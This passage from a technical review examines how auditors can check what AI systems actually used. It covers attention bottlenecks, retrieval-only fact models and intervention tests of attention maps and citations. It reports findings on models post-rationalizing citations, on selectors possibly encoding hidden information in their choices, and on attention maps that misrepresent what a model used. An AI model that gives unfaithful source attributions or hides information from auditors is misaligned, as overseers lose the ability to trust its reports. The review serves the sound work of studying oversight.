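In one task, six agents had to reach different landmarks. Agents with the bottleneck read the others' messages only 23% of the time, but finished slightly closer to their targets than agents that always read them (an average distance of 4.72 versus 4.85).

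This design gives an auditor a stronger guarantee than an attention map does. If the draw is negative, no part of the model reads G at that step. The agent chooses whether to look without using the contents of G, so the choice can't encode them. A log of the draws is therefore a complete record of access to G.

The guarantee does not cover the standard input, which the agent reads without limit. If S and G are related, the agent can also guess part of G from S without a recorded look. Goyal and colleagues assume in their derivation that S and G are independent, and they say this assumption doesn't seem to hurt their results in practice. As with any agent that has a memory, the auditor needs the log of the whole run. A recorded look shows that the agent accessed G, but not whether it used what it saw.

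### Larger vision models and robots

Researchers have since applied attention bottlenecks to larger models, mainly to save computing power or training data. Several recent agents still play or drive in small simulations. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes an agent whose gaze is a soft-edged spot defined by five numbers. *FLEET* (2026) shows attention maps from a simulated racing car but scales each map separately, so a bright area on one map may represent less attention than a dim area on another.

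In *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection*, Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues (2026) applied hard selection to large pre-trained vision models. A small selector uses a low-resolution copy of an image to pick patches, and a larger network processes only those patches at full resolution. With about 10% of the patches, one version classified 81.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 88.0% for the same model with every patch.

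The larger network can still get information about the patches that weren't selected, because it also receives a summary that the selector computed from the whole low-resolution image. Rammohan and colleagues train the two parts together and reward them for being accurate while using few patches. This kind of training can teach the selector to encode information in its choice of patches. Their system recognizes images but doesn't act.

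In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model called Seeker to find the part of a camera image that matters by predicting a robot's next action. They then freeze Seeker and train a separate network to control the robot from the cropped image. Average success on six simulated tasks was 62.6%, compared with 42.6% for the best alternative way of preparing the image. With a real robot arm, the rates were 76.7% and 48.3%, falling to 60.0% and 20.0% when they changed the lighting or background.

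Because Seeker is frozen, it can't learn to use its crops as a private code with the controlling network. But the controlling network also receives each crop's position and size, so it can still get information from the choice of crop as well as its contents. The network also receives the full image from a second camera near the robot's gripper. A log of the crops would therefore show what the robot received from only one of its two cameras.

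*Focus and Follow* (2026) comes closest to the scale of current robot agents. It works with π0.5, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The system uses attention to distribute a fixed number of patches over the image, giving more to the areas that matter to the next movement. It succeeded in 62.6% of attempts on 18 simulated household tasks, compared with 56.7% when attention from the written instruction guided the distribution. But the model still receives information from areas with fewer patches, so an auditor can't rule out that they had an effect.

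Other designs remove the bottleneck. In *Patch Policy* (2026), a robot controller receives every patch, and each patch can incorporate information from every other patch in the same frame. None of these systems both strictly excludes unselected input and operates at the scale of current agents.

### Language models that choose when to look

The variational bandwidth bottleneck has a closer counterpart in today's language-model agents. A model has to request a file or search before it sees the result, so its decision to look can't depend on contents it hasn't received. The main difference is that most developers don't penalize the model for acquiring information during training.

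Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied how well seven language models decide when to use a tool. In one task, the models had to describe people, places and other entities from real chat logs. Each model answered every question without web search, with compulsory search, and with the choice left to the model. Wu and colleagues also calculated the best score that a perfect choice could have achieved in hindsight. These are the results for four of the models, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

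| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions and did no better on average than without searching. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot, and Llama always searched. When GPT-OSS-120B already had a good answer, forcing it to search made the answer worse in 32% of cases. The presence or absence of a search in a tool-call log is therefore weak evidence of whether the model needed help to answer.

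Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help. These were generally more accurate than the model's own report, and using them to ration searches improved the scores of all six open models. Classifiers trained to predict whether a search would help were not reliable.

Training can teach a model to weigh the cost of looking. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent can pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. The original model inspected all of them at a cost of 134 and lost 40.71 overall. After training, it stopped after eight inspections at a cost of 27, chose the same option and gained 66.29. In another task, the original model committed too early and ran out of budget, while the trained model inspected all eight items, so the training had not simply taught it to look less.

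A more common approach is to subtract points for each tool call. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes one such method, meant to cut redundant calls without making answers less accurate. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can lead models to avoid tools altogether.

*LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes searching only on questions the model can answer correctly from its own knowledge. This is efficient, but it discourages searches that would have left a record of a source the model could have used. Training the refund agent this way would favor answering from the remembered 14-day rule whenever that rule was right.

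## Experiments: language models that look facts up instead of memorizing them

A retrieval trace has no entry when an agent answers from facts stored in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Their model, developed at Cornell University, is trained to look up facts in a database as it writes. If this worked completely, every fact in the model's output would come from a recorded lookup, and a question the database didn't cover would produce a visible failed lookup.

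### From a sentence to a stored fact

The training text is a set of Wikipedia articles with about 3 billion tokens. A sentence such as "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" goes through four steps:

1. A language model marks the fact. Just before the date, it inserts a lookup with an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and the value that the database should return (August 15, 1769).
2. Software copies the entity, relation and value into the database. The whole corpus yields 54.6 million such facts.
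3. A new model trains on the marked text, but its errors in predicting returned values don't count.
4. When the trained model later writes about Napoleon, it produces the lookup itself. Software finds the stored entry closest in meaning and inserts its value, and the model continues. If no entry is close enough, the software inserts "unknown".

OpenAI's GPT-4o marked lookups in a small sample of passages. It had access to each whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on information that came later in the text, which a model writing from left to right wouldn't have. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the 10% of lookups that were hardest for another model to predict. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the filtered sample to mark the remaining passages.

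Step 3 uses a masked loss:

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that the model gives to token x_t after reading the tokens before it. The mask m_t is 0 for tokens that don't count and 1 for the rest:

| Part of the training text | Counts toward the loss |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| The marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
| "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" in the lookup | Yes |
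| The marker that requests the value | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" as the returned value | No |
| The marker that closes the lookup | No |
| "August 15, 1769" in the sentence itself | Yes |

The model is still trained to predict the date in the sentence, but the date comes right after the returned value, so the model can copy it. Training therefore rewards the model for requesting Napoleon's birth date and repeating the answer, and memorizing the date helps little.

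### Scores with the database

Zhao and colleagues trained four models this way, with 124 million to 382 million parameters, and four ordinary models of the same sizes on the unmarked text. They measured the share of correct claims in generated biographies (FActScore), of correctly completed statements (T-REx), and of correct answers about little-known subjects (PopQA). The table compares the largest pair with bigger models from other developers:

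| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory, 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 21.1% | 47.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

The limited memory model comes close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and beats it on the third. The comparison somewhat favors the limited memory model, because it trained only on Wikipedia and the tests cover the kind of facts found there.

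The software also pushed the model to look things up. On T-REx, it forced a lookup at the missing word, and on the biographies it raised the probability of the marker that opens a lookup. The scores therefore measure how well the model does when pushed to use the database. An auditor who wants a complete record needs to know how often the model uses it unprompted.

Ordinary retrieval did better than the limited memory model on one of the three tests. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the four most relevant Wikipedia passages for each prompt. It completed 75.8% of the T-REx statements, compared with 58.7% for a limited memory model of the same size, probably because those statements come word for word from Wikipedia. The limited memory model did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) and PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%). GPT-2 had not been trained to use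 such passages, so it was a weak baseline.

A database also makes it easier to delete facts. In TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each, a model has to forget 5% of the material. A statistical test then compares it with a model that never trained on that part, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. Zhao and colleagues deleted the relevant database entries without retraining. The p-value was 0.70 for their 382-million-parameter model and 0.31 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned to use lookups. NPO, a leading method that retrains a model to forget, reached 0.14, but the model's score on everything else fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

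This is good evidence that the models relied on the database for these facts, but the conditions were favorable. The authors are invented, so the models could not have learned about them from other training text. GPT-4o also marked the facts in all 4,000 answers, whereas a real fact may appear in thousands of documents, worded in many ways.

### Tests with the database removed

Switching the database off tests more directly what remains in the weights. With it off, the 382-million-parameter model's FActScore fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, and its T-REx score from 58.1% to 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves facts instead of memorizing them. But the ordinary model scored 52.0% on T-REx, so the limited memory model still completed about three quarters as many statements without the database. In biographies, two of the four limited memory models were more accurate without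 the database than their ordinary counterparts.

Some of these answers may be good guesses, such as a nationality inferred from a name. For an auditor, a guess is no better than a memorized fact, because neither comes from a lookup. The low scores also don't prove that the other facts are absent. The model had learned to request a value at these points, so it may do badly without one even if the weights contain the answer. A stronger test would be to train the model to answer without lookups and measure how quickly the facts came back. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains and that better tests for it are needed.

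Sample biographies show how memorized material gets into the text. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes several about the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura. In one, the model looks up the year he joined a club. The database returns the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model writes "2013", which can only have come from its weights. An auditor can spot this by comparing the returned value with the text. But the same biography also says Itakura played baseball when he was young, and the model made no lookup for that claim, so the auditor has no returned value to compare it with.

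### Queries that people can't read

The original design can only store facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and a lookup can miss its entry or return the wrong one if the model's wording isn't close enough to the database's. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limits. Its database stores short pieces of text, each linked to the document it came from. To request one, the model writes a single marker. Software then uses the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers, as the query, finds the stored entry whose list of numbers is most similar, and inserts its text.

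The model learns to form these queries from written questions. During training, each marked fact comes with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The same model turns the question into a list of numbers q, and training pulls the query f toward it and away from the other questions in the batch. In one direction, the loss for a fact is

−log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σ_k exp(f·q_k/τ) ]

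where the sum covers all the questions in the batch and τ is 0.07. Suppose a query's match with the right question is 0.9 and its match with the only other question is 0.6. The fraction is then 0.986 and the loss is close to zero. Feldman and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 0.25, to the usual loss for predicting text, which again leaves out the returned facts.

They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. To measure what the hidden queries contribute, they also trained a version that writes out a question before each lookup. The table shows results for the 360-million-parameter models trained on general web text as well as Wikipedia:

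| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, database off | Version with written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% | 43.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| FActScore | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% | 25.0% |

Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what models know from training, and Co-LMLM could look facts up in a database of about 240 million. Ordinary retrieval is still competitive. Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM on four tests with the ordinary model when it was given Wikipedia passages, and the ordinary model did better on TriviaQA and T-REx and worse on the other two.

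With the database off, Co-LMLM answered half as many trivia questions as the ordinary model, so its training seems to have kept many well-known facts out of the weights. PopQA provides little evidence about this, because the ordinary model had learned few of the obscure facts it tests.

Written questions lowered the scores by 7 to 22 percentage points and made each query take 13 times as long to form. Part of the drop in scores may come from the search component rather than from making the queries readable. The version with written questions searched with a separate, ready-made text encoder, while Co-LMLM's search was trained together with the rest of the model. A written-question model with a search component trained for the purpose might do better.

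An auditor of Co-LMLM can still read the returned fact and open its source document, but can't read the model's query, which is a list of numbers. When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote *Rage*, expecting the novelist Jonathan Kellerman, the database returned Bob Woodward, who wrote another book with that title. When they asked for the director of a film called *The Photo*, it returned the name of a cinematographer and a description of a photography magazine. A readable query would show whether the query was wrong or the search had returned the wrong answer. Training brings the numbers close to a matching written question, so the auditor could look for the closest one, but this would only estimate what the query meant.

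Pre-training at least doesn't reward the model for turning its queries into a private code, as joint training can do with selectors. The training text already contains the right fact after each marker, so the model's query doesn't affect which fact it reads next.

Hidden queries don't prevent missed lookups. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 of these, the database returned the wrong fact, in 12 the model never looked up the detail in question, and in one it received the right fact but failed to use it. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3%, so the model often answers without a lookup when one would have helped.

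### Adding lookups to an existing model

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) starts with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and have already been through ordinary pre-training. It fine-tunes them to query an existing database, such as YAGO, which has 109 million general facts. Each of 99 relations, such as population or award, has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. The returned value goes straight into the sentence, so the model doesn't have to repeat it.

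The training again excludes returned values from the loss. It also makes 10% of lookups fail, so the model learns to fall back on its own memory. This helps an auditor, because a recorded failure shows that the next statement probably came from the weights. The auditor gets no such warning when the model doesn't try a lookup.

The 4-billion-parameter KARLA model answered 80.9% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 23.4% for the original Qwen model. When every lookup failed, KARLA scored 24.7%, so it still had about as many facts memorized as the original model. Masking returned values during fine-tuning teaches a model to use a database, but doesn't remove facts it has already memorized.

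Some of KARLA's accuracy comes from information that the model doesn't look up. Before the model starts writing, software adds a short description of each person, place or thing named in the prompt. Without these descriptions, the PopQA score falls to 67.0%. A log of the model's lookups would omit these descriptions, so the software has to record them too.

Crespin and colleagues also ran a test relevant to faithfulness. They replaced the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might have the population and area of London, and asked 1,072 questions about them. KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time. The same base model with the altered facts in its context window did so 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% of the time for the best-known entities, where it sometimes gave the memorized answer instead. KARLA's result mainly shows that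 the model looks up the right fact, since the software inserts the answer. It doesn't show whether a returned fact would change a later decision, such as whether to approve a refund.

KARLA's queries are readable, and its relation tokens work about as well as relations written out in words, so an auditor doesn't always have to give up readable queries to get good performance. However, the model can only query relations on its list, and adding one requires more training.

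### What can move out of the weights

All three designs move discrete facts such as dates, names and places into a database. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 0% and 100% of the marked facts of this kind in the database. Accuracy rose as that share increased, while general language skills stayed about the same.

But marking every fact is difficult. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the software that Feldman and colleagues used missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, a database of 240 million entries would leave out about 6 million facts, and the model would train on them as ordinary text.

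Other knowledge stays in the weights on purpose. The instructions for marking facts in Co-LMLM exclude common knowledge, dictionary definitions and anything that follows from a person's role. The model needs some of this knowledge to ask useful questions. As Crespin and colleagues point out, it's easy to think of asking for the population of Paris, but much harder to know what to ask about "9-hydroxyrisperidone". Skills stay in the weights too. On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter models of Zhao and colleagues averaged 37.8% with lookups and 37.7% without. Random guessing would give 30.7%, though, so these models had few skills to lose.

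A refund agent built this way could look up the date of order 44119 and the shop's refund period, and the log would show both. But the 14-day rule the model remembers is the kind of common knowledge the designers leave in the weights, and any habit of refusing refunds in doubtful cases would stay there too.

Nobody has shown that the approach works in a model capable of running such an agent. In these studies, the largest model pre-trained this way has 382 million parameters, and the largest training set was about 90 billion tokens of web pages plus Wikipedia. SmolLM2, an ordinary open model with 360 million parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens. KARLA works with larger models, but only by leaving their existing knowledge in place.

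An agent also needs further training after pre-training, but that training changes the model's internal states, which Co-LMLM uses to organize its database. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to keep the database matched to those states.

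## Intervention tests: do attention maps and citations show what a model used?

In an intervention test, the tester changes a source, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Crespin and colleagues ran one when they swapped facts in KARLA's database and checked whether the model repeated the altered ones. The same method can check whether an attention map or citation is faithful. If it is, changing the source it points to should affect the answer more than changing other sources does.

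For a source i in an input x, the effect is

Δ_i = F(x) − F(x with source i changed)

F is a number that summarizes the output, such as the probability of the original answer. The tester can remove, replace or edit the source. Removing the refund policy tests whether the agent needs the file. Changing its limit from 14 days to 30 tests whether the refusal depends on that limit.

### When either of two passages is enough

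Suppose the refund agent's context contains both the policy file and a help page, and each gives the 14-day limit. The agent almost always refuses if it has at least one of them. With neither, it still sometimes refuses because of what it learned in training:

| Passages in the context | Probability of refusal | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | |
| Help page only | 0.95 | 0 |
| Policy file only | 0.95 | 0 |
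| Neither | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Removing either passage alone has no effect, so a tester who removes one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignored both. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots that work from camera images. Other parts of the image, or another camera, can compensate for a missing region, so a region's effect depends on what else is visible.

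Testing every combination of 20 passages would take more than a million runs. Random hiding needs fewer. The tester hides each passage with a 50% chance in each run, then compares the runs with and without it. In the example, the agent refuses with a probability of 0.95 when the policy file is visible. When the file is hidden, the help page is also hidden half the time, so the average probability falls to 0.625. The policy file's effect is the difference, 0.325. The help page has the same effect, and an irrelevant third passage has an effect of zero. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of random masking on robot models. It blurs random sets of image patches and scores each patch by how much the robot's action changes.

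Removing or blurring a source can also make the input unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone may change the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a set of importance scores as faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for interventions of that kind. Editing a number in a policy file easily meets the second condition, but replacing the file with blank space may not. Testers can also make an equally large change to something irrelevant and see whether it has the same effect.

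### The 2019 dispute over attention

Attention maps take much less compute than intervention tests, because the model computes attention weights anyway. In 2019, researchers disagreed over whether the maps could explain the decisions of text classifiers. Those classifiers used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and which transformers have since largely replaced. The dispute is therefore no longer current, but researchers still use the tests developed in it.

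Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by how much removing each word changed the prediction. On movie reviews, the average correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Shuffling the attention weights among the words often barely changed the prediction.

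Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that a highlighted word can't be taken as the reason for a prediction. One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably give the diagnosis away. Moving attention to other words in those records did change the prediction.

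Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. A classifier that reduces a review of 179 words to a single number leaves a lot of room for such choices. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

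- They gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so the classifiers hardly needed attention and shuffling it could prove little. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the classifiers from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes, it already varied a lot.
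- They used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word on its own. On movie reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with misleading ones.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention. On movie reviews, its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

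The third test is good evidence that the original weights contained real information about which words mattered. The fourth confirms that a model can reach the same predictions with a clearly different attention map, although the maps were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants the one true explanation of a decision, but maintain that attention can still offer a plausible one. An auditor needs the true explanation, so for auditing the result favors Jain and Wallace. The two pairs later worked together on FRESH, a method that doesn't depend on attention being faithful.

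Later work supported both sides. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith had to remove many words before a classifier changed its decision. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training a second model with different attention failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. How easily one can find alternative maps may therefore depend partly on how simple the task is.

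### Why attention in a deep model need not point to the input

Jain and Wallace suspected that the maps failed because attention weights apply to internal states that already mix information from many words. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and another measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on movie reviews. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation. Attention does show how the model weighs its internal states, but earlier layers may have mixed or moved the information in them.

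In a transformer, this mixing happens again in every layer. Suppose a model reads "outside the 14-day refund window". In the top layer, the current token's attention weight on "window" is 0.9. In the layer below, the weight from "window" to "14" is 0.7. The top map then highlights "window" and shows no weight on "14", although 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the attention leads back to "14". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced a correction called attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each path through the layers in this way. Rollout assumes that information combines in proportion to the weights, but other parts of each layer also transform the information and can amplify or cancel it.

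Even within one layer, different attention weights can produce the same result. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, giving all the weight to the second produces 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that the output of an attention step doesn't determine the weights once the text has more tokens than the step has dimensions. Modern contexts have far more tokens than that. The model computed one set of weights, but other sets would have passed the same information to later layers.

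### Current tests on language models and robots

Recent experiments test directly whether changing attention changes behavior. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in small language models. They added a constant δ to the match between query and key for each of these tokens:

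a_j ∝ exp(q·k_j / √d + δ)

At the largest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions did not consistently improve. Two models didn't change, one got somewhat worse, and one improved at some distances and got worse at others. Inserting commas at natural boundaries in the text did improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help because of what the model computes at them, not because of how much attention they receive. However, they measured the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away and tested the largest model with only two random seeds.

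*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Attention to the forbidden word inside the instruction averaged 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. An auditor could not have used these averages to tell whether the model would follow the instruction. But an average over many attention calculations can hide a difference in one of them.

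Robotics researchers still present attention maps as explanations. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes its maps, which highlight robot arms and object handles, as "providing high interpretability". *VLA-Trace* (2026) combines maps with knockout tests, which disable part of a model, but still interprets attention as showing which image regions the model uses to choose its actions.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well attention matches what matters in four precision tasks, such as plugging in a connector. People marked the relevant parts of the camera images, and only 16.3% of the attention of π0.5, the robot model, fell on them. The researchers then blurred small regions and measured each one's effect as

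r(S) = L(image with region S blurred) − L(original image)

where L is the model's error in predicting the correct action. They trained a small network to predict these effects from the unaltered image. The network put 40.3% of its weight on the marked regions, so the measured effects agreed with human judgment much better than attention did.

Zhu and colleagues also used the network's output to retrain the robot model's attention. The share of attention on relevant regions rose to 35.7%, and success in the four tasks rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. Because this training rewarded the model for producing sensible-looking maps, an auditor could no longer treat such a map as independent evidence. They caution that blurring produces unusual images and that the measured effects are estimates of relevance, not strong evidence of causation.

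In *STAR* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues changed the internal states of π0.5 and checked whether its attention maps revealed the change. In the last third of the layers, they replaced each layer's update with a running average that also included updates from preceding layers. They then hid the object that the robot had to handle and measured how far the internal state h moved:

‖h_hidden − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

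Near the output, this ratio was 0.056 for the ordinary model and 0.087 for the altered one, an increase of 55%. Hiding random pixels or a piece of background of similar size had about half as much effect as hiding the object. But the two versions' attention maps looked alike, and the share of attention on the object barely changed.

An auditor who compared only the maps would have missed a large change in how strongly the object affected the model. The experiment covers one model on one benchmark, and the intervention changed internal states rather than attention itself. It shows that similar maps can accompany different uses of the same object, but not how often this happens in unaltered models. Some maps do pass an intervention test. When Mott and colleagues set their agent's faint attention weights to zero, its scores held up.

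### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model also used the source to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question of Germany's capital. A model that answers "Berlin" from its weights and then cites a document that happens to contain the fact is post-rationalizing, and its citation is correct but not faithful. A check that only compares the claim with the document can't detect this.

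Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They used real search questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations.
2. The researchers take a short statement that has a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
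3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The appended words add no facts, so Wallat and colleagues assume that a model citing them is only matching words. In the second run, the model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. Among these, the results depended heavily on where the words had been planted:

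| Document with the planted words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 57% in the abstract is the rate at which the model cited planted words in one kind of document. It doesn't directly measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The test also can't show whether the source that the model originally cited affected the answer, because it never removes or edits that source.

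The results also depend on whether the planted words are useless to the model. In a random document, "Emperor penguin" has no relevant context. At the end of a passage about large penguins, the same words might look like an answer, and the model might use them. This could explain part of the gap between 12% and 57%. Command R+ also predicts which documents to cite before it writes its answer, so the planted words may change that choice and everything after it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the insertion doesn't change how the model produces the answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. They tested only one model. Researchers reran the test with tighter controls in 2026.

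### Inside a model as it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), Ian van Dort and Heuss then studied the internal process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as it answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each prompt once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied selected internal states from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. This applies the same kind of intervention test to a part of the model instead of a source. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls them the gold standard for finding which part of a model is responsible for a behavior, but notes that they take a lot of computation.

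They measured the model's preference D for starting a citation with "[" over ending the sentence with a period. The score for a patch was

(D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

A score of 1 means copying a state from the run with the relevant document fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

No single part of the model controlled citation. An early layer appeared to mark that "Uganda" was in both the document and the question, and many later parts contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of these later parts could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if citing depended on how the model had found the answer.

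Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while leaving the answers mostly intact. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified ones. This suggests that the process that determines whether the model cites a source can be separate from the one that produces the answer, and that it often works by matching names. The results don't prove that the citations were unfaithful, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and because tampering could also change the output of a mechanism that normally reports sources faithfully. They identified these parts using simple questions with a single document. When they strengthened the same parts by 20% on harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited all the required documents and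 no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a clear effect but still a very low rate.

### Finding sources by removing context

An auditor can also ignore the model's own citations and calculate which passages mattered. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sentences from the context and measures how likely the original answer remains. It then fits a formula of the form

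score ≈ w_0 + Σ_i w_i s_i

where s_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent. The sentences with the largest weights w_i become the sources. The score rises with the probability of the original answer.

In the refund example, fitting this formula directly to the four probabilities gives each passage a weight of 0.325, so the method detects both even though removing either one alone has no effect. But the formula predicts a refusal probability of 0.46 with neither passage, when the true figure is 0.30. It adds separate contributions, so it can't represent that one passage is enough. Van Dort and Heuss also point out that such methods can require a lot of computation and that removing whole sentences may miss subtler influences.

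Researchers can check the resulting ranking with another intervention. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for written reasoning by removing up to 20% of the earlier steps, starting with those a method ranks highest, and measuring how much less likely a later step becomes. A good ranking produces a steep fall in that probability. The same check would work for passages, though duplicates outside the removed group could keep the probability high.

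### One answer, an average rate and a live agent

Suppose the refund agent refuses order 44119 in 19 of 20 runs with the original policy and in 1 of 20 runs with a 30-day limit. This would be strong evidence that the number in the file can determine the decision for this order and this version of the model. The auditor needs several runs because models usually choose their words partly at random. The auditor also needs the exact contents of the original context, which the log for order 44119 doesn't include.

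This result doesn't settle how the agent reached its original refusal. The file and the model's memory both gave 14 days, so the weights may have acted like the second passage in the earlier example. The agent may have produced the limit from memory and used the file only in the edited runs, where the two disagreed. In that case, removing the file might change nothing, even though editing it reverses the decision. The edit shows that the agent would follow a different policy, which is often what an operator cares about, but it doesn't fully show an auditor where the 14 days came from in the original run.

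Testers can measure how often a model's answers change when they alter the sources it cites. This rate helps a company choose between models, but it doesn't identify which citations are unfaithful. If 90% of citations pass, an auditor looking at one disputed refund still doesn't know whether its citation is among the other 10%. The rate also depends on the test material, as the gap between 12% and 57% for Command R+ shows, and further training can change it.

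A live agent chooses its own sources, so removing one can change everything it does next. *Project Ariadne* (2026) edits a step in an agent's reasoning and reruns everything after it, which measures the edit's total effect on the outcome. But if an auditor removes the refund policy file and reruns the agent, the agent might search for the rule, find the help page and refuse the refund anyway. The total effect would be zero, even though the agent used the policy file in the first run.

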